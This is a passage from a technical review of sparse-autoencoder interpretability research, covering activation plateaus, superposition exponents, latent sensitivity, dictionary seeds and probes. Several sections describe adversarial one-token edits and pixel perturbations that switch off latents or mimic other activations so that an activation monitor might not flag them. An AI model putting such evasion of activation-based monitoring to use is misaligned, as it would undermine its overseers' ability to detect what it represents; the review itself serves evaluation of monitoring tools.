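Lee and Heimersheim also repeated Gurnee's comparison. At layer 6, replacing the evenly spread noise with mixtures of the same length removed most of the gap for autoencoders with various numbers of active latents. The match was worse at some other layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) summarises the follow-up work as showing that Gurnee's effect disappears with a different baseline, which is fair for layer 6 but too strong for the whole model.

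Lee and Heimersheim then perturbed activations along the decoder directions of latents that were inactive in the text. Every dictionary's directions had more effect than evenly spread noise, but some had less effect than random mixtures. Directions from dictionaries with fewer active latents per token had more effect. Surprisingly, dictionaries trained to preserve the model's predictions, instead of just its activations, did not have more influential directions than ordinary ones. They suspect that these dictionaries' directions are spread more evenly over the space. If a latent's direction affects the model more than evenly spread noise, that is therefore weak evidence that the latent is a real feature, since random vectors with the right covariance can pass the same test.

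### Activations assembled from latents

If real activations are just sums of latents, an activation assembled from other latents should behave like a real one. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this after the first layer of GPT-2 small. They replaced each active latent in a real activation with another of the same strength, then decoded the result. In the simplest version, they picked the replacements at random. In another, they picked replacements that were active about as often as the originals. In the most careful version, they also matched how closely the other latents' directions aligned with the strongest latent's.

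They then moved 1,000 real activations towards each kind of target and recorded where the last layer's activation changed fastest. Because the targets were at different distances, they also measured this point as a share of the whole path:

| Target | Length of disturbance at the steepest change | Share of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 20.6 | 52% |
| Latents matched for frequency and alignment | 21.7 | 56% |
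| Latents matched for frequency | 24.8 | 57% |
| Latents picked at random | 25.7 | 55% |
| Random activation | 26.2 | 65% |

When measured by length, the most carefully assembled activations gave results closest to those of real ones. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that relationships between latents matter and that a real activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents". But much of this advantage came from the carefully assembled activations being a shorter distance away. When measured as a share of the path, even activations made from randomly picked latents came about as close to the real result as the carefully assembled ones did.

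A second experiment supports the conclusion better. Giglemiani and colleagues started from each kind of activation, moved towards random ones and recorded how far they had moved when the last layer's activation had shifted by a fixed distance. Real activations had the flattest plateaus. The plateaus around the most carefully assembled activations were no flatter than those around random ones, and activations matched only for frequency had the steepest slopes. The autoencoder's reconstruction error explained little of these differences. A list of latents can therefore describe reasonably well where an activation lies, but an arbitrary list of the same length decodes to a point that the network does not stabilise. The experiment covered one layer of one small model, so it can't show whether better dictionaries would give the same result.

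### Comparing two directions with their mixture

In a more recent test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared perturbations along each of two candidate feature directions with perturbations along mixtures of the two. This comparison avoids the question of how sensitive the network should be to a feature direction relative to noise. If later layers apply a separate threshold to each feature, a perturbation split between two features should have to be larger to cross either threshold.

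They usually perturbed layer 2 and measured the change at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 texts of five tokens each. For each pair of directions, they found the largest change that each direction could cause and set a threshold at half of the smaller one. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which the change exceeds this threshold. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions. A mixing angle φ of 0 degrees stands for the first direction, 90 degrees for the second and 45 degrees for an even mixture. If α is the plateau-breaking angle for a mixture, we can plot

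x = sin α × cos φ / sin α₁

y = sin α × sin φ / sin α₂

The pure directions then lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), whatever their individual sensitivities. For the mixtures in between, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted a curve called a superellipse:

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

With p = 2, the curve is an arc of a circle, and only the size of the disturbance matters. As p grows, the curve bulges outwards and approaches a square, which corresponds to two independent thresholds. If both pure directions break the plateau at 30 degrees, the even mixture also breaks it at 30 degrees when p is 2, at 32 degrees when p is 2.42, and at 45 degrees when p is infinite.

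The team tested three kinds of candidate feature. The first was contrastive directions, each the average difference between activations for matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There were 33 of these, covering 14 general concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. The second was directions found by MELBO, a method by Andrew Mack and Alex Turner that searches, without labelled texts, for directions that cause large changes in later layers. The third was the decoder directions of the 33 most active latents in a public autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B.

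There were also three kinds of control directions. The first came from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which real activations vary most, and the second were random. The strictest were random-difference directions, each the average of 30 differences between randomly paired texts. These were built like the contrastive directions, except that the pairs did not share a concept, and building them never involved subtracting the activation under test.

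The table below gives the results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column, calculated from the average p, shows how much larger the sine of the angle has to be for an even mixture.

| Kind of direction | Average p | 95% interval | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
| Latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random difference | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
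| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The candidates are above 2 and the controls are close to 2, but the effect is small. A mixture of two contrastive directions needs a push only about 6% larger, whereas fully independent thresholds would require one 41% larger. The evidence is strongest for contrastive directions and weakest for MELBO, whose interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps with the random-difference control's. MELBO also selects directions for their large effects, so it could favour directions with less sensitive neighbours whether or not they are features.

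### Why the exponent has to exceed 2

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the effect of a disturbance v depends on a sum over all features,

w₁|f₁ · v|ᵖ + w₂|f₂ · v|ᵖ + w₃|f₃ · v|ᵖ + …

where fᵢ is the direction of a feature and wᵢ its sensitivity. When p = 2, this sum equals v · Av for a single matrix A, however many features there are. In d dimensions, such a matrix has at most d perpendicular directions with their own sensitivities, and these determine its response to every other direction. It can't make each of 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions more sensitive than all mixtures of features.

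We can see the difference by assuming that these 100,000 features have random directions and equal sensitivities. For a disturbance of length 1, the sum is approximately:

| p | Disturbance along a feature | Disturbance in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.4 | 24.4 |
| 2.4 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

At p = 2, a feature hardly stands out, because the feature itself contributes 1 and its small overlaps with all the others contribute 24.4. The largest value in any direction is about 35, and it occurs along mixtures of features rather than single features. Higher powers shrink the small overlaps much more than the large one, so at p = 4 a disturbance along a feature counts more than 50 times as much as a random one.

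This kind of error correction therefore requires an exponent above 2, but 2.4 would provide only weak protection in this example. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their candidates match the model's real features only approximately. They also assume, when fitting p to a pair of directions, that all other features contribute almost nothing. In the table, however, the other features contribute 0.6 at p = 3, compared with 1 from the feature itself. This constant background would make the fitted exponent too low.

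### Other models, rotated directions and a toy network

The contrastive result also held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi families. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did not report results for latents or MELBO directions in these models. They also varied the layers, threshold, text source and measure of change, and tried adding vectors instead of rotating. The average p for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout.

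Another test gradually turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones. The exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to about 2.0. The fitting procedure was the same at every step, which makes it less likely that the procedure produces the values above 2.

The method makes the two directions in a pair perpendicular before mixing them, which distorts directions that already overlap. The team therefore excluded 210 of the 528 contrastive pairs, including many pairs of natural languages, because their cosine similarity was 0.1 or more. This restriction matters for superposition because the test is least able to examine pairs such as French and Spanish, which may interfere with each other more than wealth and gender do.

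Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested the method on a toy network with known features, from *A tale of three theories* (Vaintrob, 2026). The network receives a noisy list of features, exactly two of which are on, and has to recover the clean list. It has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. Its weights are random, apart from a few settings that the team tuned for accuracy. Each neuron sums its inputs and applies tanh³, which pushes small sums close to 0 and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones, much like a restoring function.

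For true features, p was between 3 and 3.4, and it was highest where the most features shared the neurons. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave a p of 2.3 to 2.6, similar to the contrastive directions in language models. In one example with 8,192 features, perturbations along each of two single features ended the plateau at lengths of about 4.1 to 4.3, while an even mixture of the two ended it at 4.7 and a random direction at 5.9.

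In the toy network, the method detected error correction where it existed, and imperfect candidates lowered the exponent. This does not establish that the true exponent in a language model is about 3, because many combinations of true exponent and misalignment would give 2.4. An active feature in the toy network has a strength of 1, and the plateau broke only at about four times that strength, so the experiment tests how the network responds to extreme inputs more than how it distinguishes a present feature from an absent one.

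### Other explanations for plateaus

A plateau alone is weak evidence of error correction in superposition. To predict well, a model has to give similar outputs for the slightly different activations that similar texts produce, even if every feature has its own dimension. Training can therefore make a model robust around familiar activations without any mechanism for removing interference. Janiak and colleagues found that plateaus sharpen during training, which is consistent with both error correction and this more general robustness.

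Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus may reflect such learned robustness, perhaps as broad basins around familiar activations. They point out that p would still differ between candidate features and controls. Learned robustness alone does not predict this difference, although a model trained to distinguish men from women and poverty from wealth could develop separate thresholds for these concepts without superposition.

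They also consider that real activations may lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the whole space. Later layers could then push a disturbed activation back towards the surface without correcting individual features. This would explain why random noise has little effect. It less easily explains why a mixture of two feature directions, such as poverty and female, would have less effect than either one alone, since texts about poor women exist and their activations should also lie near the surface. When the team steered Gemma-2-9B with this mixture, the model wrote about a homeless woman with no money. But a straight path towards a mixture could leave a curved surface sooner than a path along a single direction, so the experiments don't exclude the manifold explanation.

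A high exponent p is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary tests, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximise p and found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. Without separate evidence that a direction is a feature, such as matched texts that differ in one concept, p can count against a candidate but can't confirm it.

### From a sensitive direction to a detection

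None of these experiments tested whether a latent's on/off reading is reliable. They perturbed activations along decoder directions, but the reading depends on the encoder weights and on a threshold that has no fixed relationship to the plateau-breaking angle.

Suppose that an activation has length 100 and that a latent scores 0 on it. If the latent's encoder and decoder both have length 1 and point in the same direction, and its threshold is 1.5, rotating the activation less than 1 degree towards that direction switches the latent on. The later layers might not change much until the rotation reaches 30 degrees. Between those angles, the latent is on but hardly affects the network. Conversely, the later layers could respond strongly to the direction while the latent misses the feature in ordinary text because its threshold is badly placed.

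The 33 latents in the test were also the most active of about 16,000, whereas the latents that dropped out when text was paraphrased in Huang and colleagues' experiments were mostly rare. A more direct test would rotate activations towards both common and rare latents, record each latent's value and the change in later layers, and measure how often the latent and the later layers switch at similar angles.

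## Tests that change the input

Changing the input doesn't allow the exact control that rotating an activation does, but anyone can read the new text or look at the new picture and judge whether a detection should have changed.

### Writing more texts like those that activate a latent

Researchers usually label a latent by reading texts on which it fires. If all of them mention bad weather, the latent gets the label "bad weather". These texts leave out any mentions of bad weather on which the latent stays off. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, address this by measuring how likely a latent is to fire on texts similar to those that activate it. Huang and colleagues later adapted the measure to paraphrases when they studied losses in TopK dictionaries.

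Tian and colleagues first search 2 million tokens of ordinary text for places where the latent fires and keep 15 excerpts, each with ten tokens on either side of the activating one. Ten excerpts contain the strongest activations, and the other five come from a sample that favours strong ones. The language model GPT-4.1-mini then reads the excerpts and writes ten new texts with the traits they share. The team runs these texts through the model under study, and the latent's sensitivity is the share of them on which it fires.

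GPT-4.1-mini is given no description of the latent. In early trials, adding automatically written descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were too general. Without descriptions, a bad label can't cause a low score, but a narrow latent can score well under a broad label. If a latent fires only on storms at sea, the new texts will be about storms at sea, and the latent can score 1.0 even if its label is "bad weather".

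Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They kept only latents that fired often enough to supply 15 excerpts and still fired on at least 90% of those excerpts after shortening. Most of the 2,061 latents that passed had high sensitivity, but the scores ranged from 0 to 1.

Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with an automated interpretability score. To calculate that score, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict where the latent fires. Among 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of 0.2 or lower. So about 6% of the latents that seemed easiest to describe missed at least half of the new texts.

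Ten texts per latent is a small sample. If each of the 1,347 latents fired on 80% of similar texts, about 44 would still score 0.5 or lower by chance, so some of the 82 may be more robust than their scores suggest. But chance would almost never produce a score of 0.2 or lower, so it can't explain the 23 lowest scores.

### Were the new texts really similar?

A latent should stay off if the new text lacks the property it detects. To check whether the generated texts had it, Tian and colleagues showed annotators several activating excerpts and one further text, without saying where that text came from. They used only latents with high interpretability scores. The annotators judged 79% of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate the latent "indistinguishable" from the excerpts, compared with 83% of 24 texts that did activate it. They rated only one of the 62 "unrelated". They also rated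 all 16 texts written for other latents as weakly related or unrelated.

Badly written texts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. The latents might still track some property that people don't notice, but then their apparent meaning would mislead anyone who relied on it.

Short texts explain some of the failures. In about 30% of the generated texts, five or fewer tokens came before the one that should have activated the latent. A transformer's activation at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so these texts gave the model little context. Latents failed to activate on them more often. Eight highly interpretable latents had a sensitivity of exactly 0, and for three of them the cause may have been texts that began with the target word.

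Another known cause is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Training rewards a dictionary for using few latents, so a general latent such as "math" may stay off when a more specific one such as "algebra" fires. The active latents still show that the text is about mathematics, but someone who monitors only the general latent will miss it.

### Sensitivity and specificity

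High sensitivity doesn't mean that a latent fires only on its concept. That property is specificity, the probability that the latent stays off when the concept is absent. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sentences mention bad weather, and that two invented latents respond as follows:

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on the 100 sentences about bad weather | 60 | 100 |
| Fires on the 9,900 other sentences | 0 | 300 |
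| Sensitivity | 60% | 100% |
| Specificity | 100% | 97% |
| Share of firings that are correct | 100% | 25% |

Latent B scores higher than latent A on a sensitivity test, but someone who reads only the activating texts will think that A is perfect and B is poor. Although latent B has a specificity of 97%, three quarters of its firings are false alarms because bad weather is rare.

Lowering a latent's threshold raises its sensitivity but lowers its specificity, and a latent that fires on every text has a sensitivity of 1. A gain in sensitivity is therefore hard to interpret without a count of false alarms. For example, Huang and colleagues' repaired dictionaries also fired more often on unrelated text. For Tian and colleagues' latents, the interpretability score partly accounts for false alarms, because a good description must also predict when a latent does not fire.

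### Wider dictionaries

Tian and colleagues also compared 29 public JumpReLU dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with about a million. The decline remained when they gave every dictionary the same mix of rare and common latents. It also appeared in smaller dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. These covered seven designs, including Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones to avoid other problems of scale.

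The true decline may be steeper, because the inclusion criteria removed 51% of latents at the smallest width among the 29 dictionaries and 79% at the largest. If the removed latents are less reliable than the rest, excluding them helps the widest dictionaries most. But some may only need more context than a short excerpt provides, and this method can't test those.

At a given width, sensitivity was higher in dictionaries with more active latents per token. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rare latents, and almost no effect of width. The results on width may differ because their widest dictionary was only four times as large as their narrowest, compared with 16 times here.

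The studies probably disagree over the number of active latents because they chose different cases. Tian and colleagues' new texts mostly imitate examples of strong activation, and a lower cutoff makes it easier for them to activate the latent. Huang and colleagues followed every latent that was active on the original text, so a lower cutoff added borderline latents to their sample.

### Replacing one token

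Li and colleagues looked for the most damaging small edit rather than a typical one. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B on short texts such as news headlines, film reviews and chatbot requests. After each text they added the words "The previous sentence is about" and read the latents at the last token, which came after the edit. They used an automated search to choose one token to replace in the original text or to add at its end, repeated the search for every position, and averaged the results.

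The first tests aimed to change the whole set of active latents. Li and colleagues measured overlap, the share of the *k* highest-scoring latents on one text that are also among the *k* highest on another. An untargeted search, which aims only to make the set as different as possible, reduced overlap with the original text from 100% to roughly 20–30%. For example, replacing "Depot" with "UITableView", a term from iPhone programming, in the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" left an overlap of 23.8%. Pairs of unrelated texts in the study had overlaps below 30%, or below 35% for the smallest model, so replacing one token could change the set about as much as switching to an unrelated text.

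A targeted search has to make the set of active latents resemble the set for a particular unrelated text. It could nearly double the overlap with that text, typically to somewhat under 60%. Li and colleagues think targeted searches had less effect than untargeted ones because suppressing the strongest latents is easier than activating a specific new set.

The second set of tests used the search to try to switch five selected latents per text on or off, one at a time. This worked for over 60% of the selected latents, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch them off. Replacing "to" with "mycelium" in "Colgate to cut workforce" moved one latent from 4th place to 1,247th. Replacing "bounce" with "estate" in "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut" moved another from 9,715th place to 9th.

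For single latents, targeted searches did better than untargeted ones, largely because of how Li and colleagues selected the latents. In the targeted tests, each latent was on for one text and off for the other, so it was known to be able to switch. In the untargeted tests, they chose the latents with the highest or lowest values on the original text. The search consistently failed to activate the lowest ones, but this isn't evidence that they are robust, because many of them are probably dead, meaning that no input activates them.

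The attacks on whole sets also worked at other depths. Untargeted edits had a larger effect in deeper layers, while targeted edits ended with lower overlaps there, partly because the overlaps started lower. Edits found on one model had a weaker but noticeable effect on other models. Li and colleagues ran every search on a single graphics processor and expect that more computation would make the attacks stronger.

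### Replacing a word with a synonym

Li and colleagues also tested edits that nobody had designed to do damage. For each text, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 versions with one token replaced by a synonym. The table shows the average overlap with the original set and the share of selected latents that switched:

| Model and dictionary size | Overlap | Selected latents switched on | Selected latents switched off |
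|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 | 73.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 | 70.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 | 71.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 | 68.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | 66.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A synonym therefore replaced about three in ten members of the set without switching a single selected latent. This is possible if many members of the set are close to the cut while the selected latents are far from it. Suppose that 100 latents are in the set and that a synonym shifts each score by a random amount, which follows the same bell curve for all of them. If we measure each latent's gap to the cut in standard deviations of that shift, the losses could look like this:

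| Latents in the set | Gap to the cut | Chance of dropping out | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 lowest | 0.2 | 42% | 29.4 |
| 25 in the middle | 2 | 2.3% | 0.6 |
| 5 highest | 6 | one in a billion | 0.0 |

The set loses 30 of its 100 members, so the overlap is 70%, but a test of only the five highest latents would show no change. These numbers are invented, but Huang and colleagues measured the same pattern under paraphrase. Latents often dropped out near the cutoff but very rarely far above it.

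The zeros for switching latents on are less informative because Li and colleagues used the untargeted selection here, which takes the latents with the lowest values. Even the automated search couldn't activate those, so the zeros don't show whether synonyms can activate latents just below the cut. Li and colleagues also don't report how often latents in the middle of the set switched off in this control, although most members of a set are neither extremely high nor right at the cut.

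The overlap figures may also overstate how many latents switched on or off in the Gemma models. The overlap measure ranks latents against one another, so a latent can leave the top *k* while its score stays above its own JumpReLU threshold.

Even with these limits, the control helps to interpret the attacks. Untargeted attacks removed 70% to 80% of the original set, but an ordinary synonym would have removed about 30%, so much of the damage to whole sets doesn't require an attacker. The strongest latents survived every synonym but usually switched off when a search chose the token, which makes them reliable in ordinary use but not against an attacker.

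### Did the edit change the meaning?

The attacks are evidence of fragility only if the right reading stayed the same. Li and colleagues use the number of edited tokens as a stand-in for the change in meaning, and assume that the two are proportional within limits:

L₁ × edits ≤ change in meaning ≤ L₂ × edits

Here L₁ and L₂ are fixed positive constants, but both limits are doubtful. Changing "now" to "not" in "The dose is now safe" reverses the meaning with one edit, so L₂ would have to be large. "The ferry is late because of a storm" and "A storm has delayed the ferry" differ by many edits but mean nearly the same thing, so L₁ would have to be close to zero. With such loose limits, the number of edits hardly constrains the change in meaning.

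Some of the successful attacks changed the text's meaning. In one targeted attack, replacing "sales" with "defenses" in "Federated sales decline in August" raised the headline's overlap with one about the runner Hicham El Guerrouj from 27.1% to 61.3%. "Defenses" is a common word in sports reporting, so some of the new latents may have been correct. Similarly, a latent for computer code should probably fire when "UITableView" appears in a headline. Unlike Tian and colleagues, Li and colleagues did not ask people to judge the edited texts, although a separate classifier could usually still recognise the text's broad category from the model's activations.

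Changing one word can switch off even a well-labelled latent. Li and colleagues chose a latent in Gemma 2 9B that fires on words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". One of the sentences that activated it most strongly described a man who, despite several stab wounds, got hold of a radio and hurled it at a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switched the latent off at "hurled". The edited sentence is odd, but the man still hurls the radio, so a latent for such verbs should have stayed on. They present this as an illustration and don't report how often such edits failed to switch a latent off.

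Replacing words with synonyms avoids most of this objection, since synonyms are meant to preserve meaning. But some latents track the replaced word itself and should change, so the fall in overlap to about 70% includes an unknown number of correct changes.

### Images that imitate other images

An attacker can slightly change every pixel in an image without making it look different to a person. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, used this to make the internal representation of one image resemble that of another. They searched for a version of a source image, such as a car, whose activation at a chosen layer was as close as possible to that of a guide image, such as a dog. They usually changed each pixel's colour values by no more than 10 on a scale from 0 to 255.

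Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of source and guide images and altered each source so that its activation matched the guide's at a late, 4,096-neuron layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier. The network assigned the altered image to the guide's class in 95% of cases and never to the source's. In 71% of cases for the same network, the altered image and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours among the activations of other images. By these measures, the altered image's activation looked like an ordinary activation for the guide's class, so a monitor for unusual activations might not flag it.

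The attack also changed which neurons were active. Sabour and colleagues divided the number of neurons active for both the source and the altered image by the number active for at least one of them. This ratio was 78% in the first layer and 12% in the late layer. If the two sets in the late layer were the same size, they shared about 21% of their neurons, which is close to the overlap that Li and colleagues' attacks left in language models. The similarity may be a coincidence, since Sabour and colleagues counted neurons and Li and colleagues counted latents.

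The experiment also shows that an analysis based only on the Jacobian approximation, which treats the network as linear around the original image, can badly underestimate what an attacker can do with a change that people barely see. When Sabour and colleagues used this approximation to choose the pixel changes, they could not reduce the distance between the two representations below 80% of its original value. With the real network, they reduced it to 12% on average at the late layer.

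This effect does not require learned features. The same attack also reduced the distance to 12% in a network with random orthogonal weights and to 26% in one with ordinary random weights. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's architecture may be part of the cause. They had less success with low-resolution images and handwritten digits, which often required changes large enough to leave visible traces of the guide.

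### Editing one attribute of a photograph

Sabour and colleagues changed an image's representation while keeping its meaning fixed. The reverse test changes one part of the meaning and checks whether the right latents respond. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses an image generator to make pairs of pictures for this test. In 2,933 pairs, one attribute of a bird changes, such as its breast going from plain to spotted. In another 2,534, one kind of object, such as an umbrella, disappears from a scene.

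They trained sparse autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents on the outputs of two image models: CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. They then used ordinary labelled photographs to find the single latent, or group of up to three, that best matched each attribute. A group counts as active if any of its latents is active, which allows for concepts that the autoencoder has split across several latents. Groups matched the labels better than single latents did.

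For each edited pair, a group scores +1 if it switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. Klotz and colleagues' TAPAScore is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones. A perfect dictionary would score 2 on the birds, where each edit adds one attribute and removes another, and 1 on the scenes, where edits only remove objects. Trained dictionaries scored clearly above zero, and untrained ones close to zero.

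Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. The clearest case was TopK on CLIP's representations of birds, where the response peaked at a small size and then fell sharply while the match to the labels kept improving. For scenes, three of the four dictionary types also responded less well at the largest sizes. A latent can match a label by tracking something that usually accompanies the attribute, and then it won't respond when only the attribute changes. For example, the latent that best matched "sports ball" in one dictionary fired most strongly on four tennis photographs, one of which showed no ball. It might well stay on if someone edited the ball out of a tennis photograph.

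The effect of size was weaker for DINOv2, and with that model the Matryoshka dictionaries that responded best to edits of birds were the largest ones. Overfitting may also contribute to the effect, since the bird collection is small. Klotz and colleagues saw signs of it in the reconstruction error of two types of dictionary, but they report none for TopK dictionaries, whose response fell most.

Klotz and colleagues also checked attributes that the edit should not have changed. Groups matched to those attributes switched in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues describe this drift as low, though none of these groups should have switched. Imperfect edits probably account for some of the switches. In a blind check, people rejected about one in ten bird pairs that had passed an automatic filter.

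One group of latents matched to orange upperparts fired mostly on birds with orange underparts, so it had apparently learned the colour without its location. Mistakes in the labels also affect the results. Another group fired on a bird with a visibly striped breast that the annotators had not labelled as striped, and the matching procedure counted this correct detection as an error. On the bird photographs, all four types of dictionary matched the labelled attributes much less well than simple classifiers trained on the same CLIP representations. The classifiers had the advantage of seeing the labels during training, but their accuracy shows that the representations contain information about the attributes that individual latents and small groups of latents do not isolate.

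## Whether the instability lies in the network or in the dictionary

A latent can flip because the network's representation changed or because the dictionary misses information that is still in the activation. For example, when rewording a sentence switches off the latent for bad weather, the network may have stopped representing bad weather, or the activation may still contain that information in a form the latent no longer detects.

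A latent can flip even when the feature it tracks does not change. Suppose bad weather has strength 3 along a direction w, and the latent's encoder weights are 0.8w + 0.6v, where v is a perpendicular direction for another feature, such as formal language. With a threshold of 2, the latent scores 2.4 and is on. If the new wording lowers the component along v from 0 to −1, the score falls to 1.8 and the latent switches off, although the component for bad weather is still 3. A detector that read only along w would give the same score for both wordings.

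Researchers can investigate whether the instability lies in the network or in the dictionary by measuring the concept with a different method, retraining the dictionary on the same network, or checking whether the feature is still present in later layers.

### Reading the same activation with a probe

A linear probe is a classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept in an activation. Like a latent's encoder, it computes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, but it is not trained for reconstruction or sparsity. If a latent flips and a probe for the same concept does not, the instability probably comes from the dictionary.

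Li and colleagues used probes to check what their one-token attacks had done to the models. They trained a probe for each of four concepts in each of three models, and every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran each probe on 600 attacked texts. The table shows how much the share of missed detections rose, in percentage points:

| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
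|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business news | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Art or humanities | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The largest rise was only 27 more misses in 600 texts. The models' own summaries of the attacked texts also rarely reflected the inserted token. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks alter the autoencoder's feature activations without substantially changing the model's internal representation.

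The probes support a narrower conclusion, because they tested broad categories rather than the concepts whose latents had flipped. After "UITableView" replaces "Depot" in a headline about Office Depot's profits, the headline is still business news, but a latent for shops might correctly switch off. The attack changes only one token, and a text of ten or twenty tokens usually contains several clues to its category. The check also counted only misses, so it would not reveal a probe that had started detecting its concept everywhere.

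A more direct check would be to train a probe for the concept described by the flipped latent's label. For the latent that switched off at "hurled" once the sentence included "Mesozoic", the probe would test for verbs of sudden movement at that same word. If the probe also failed to detect the concept, the activation itself would probably have changed.

Probes can also find information that no single latent carries. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studied PolarBERT, a transformer that analyses flashes of light recorded by IceCube, a neutrino telescope in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers, and the researchers trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on these summaries. A probe on the 256 numbers explained 52% of the variation in how closely an event's light followed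 a straight line. The best single latent explained 12%, and a selection procedure needed 128 latents to reach 90% of what all 1,024 explained together. Someone who looked for one latent would wrongly conclude that the network had not learned this property.

### How absorption hides a feature

Feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one, causes such misses even for simple concepts. In an example from Chanin and colleagues, a dictionary has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Let l and n be perpendicular directions of length 1 for these two properties, so that the activation at "lion" is l + n. The dictionary can reconstruct this activation with two latents, one for each direction, or with a single latent that has direction (l + n)/√2 and value √2. Both are exact, but the second uses one fewer latent, which training rewards.

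For this to work, the general latent has to stay off at "lion". Its encoder can do this with the weights l − n, which give a score of 1 at "lamp" and 0 at "lion". A probe along l would score 1 at both.

The usual checks would not expose the miss. The reconstruction has no error, and the general latent's label looks right because every text that activates it contains a word starting with L. If an experimenter changed "lamp" to "lion", the latent would switch off and the experimenter would record an unstable detection, even though the network's representation of the first letter had not changed.

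More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on 5 million to 500 million activations, and those trained on less data often had less absorption than the one trained on the most.

### Retraining with a different seed

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random weights determined by a number called the seed. Retraining with a different seed changes the autoencoder but not the network's activations, so any latent that disappears must have depended partly on the autoencoder.

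The latents in a dictionary have no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, so paired latents that count as shared can switch at different points. But most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly dissimilar, so the exact cutoff matters less.

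Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using different random seeds but the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two shared only 42% of their latents. For dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They also trained seven more dictionaries for Pythia. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

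Latents that appeared in only one dictionary were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another dictionary fired on small groups of characters inside longer words and had an almost unrelated direction. A monitor built on the second dictionary would lack the first dictionary's detector for these country names, even though both dictionaries describe the same network.

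The overlap between seeds depended heavily on the dictionary's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU dictionaries, had found over 90% of latents shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK, even at the same sparsity. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew wider or kept more latents active, and it rose with longer training. In Huang and colleagues' much shorter runs, however, longer training made rare latents less likely to fire on paraphrases. A latent that reappears under another seed may therefore still fail to fire when the text is reworded.

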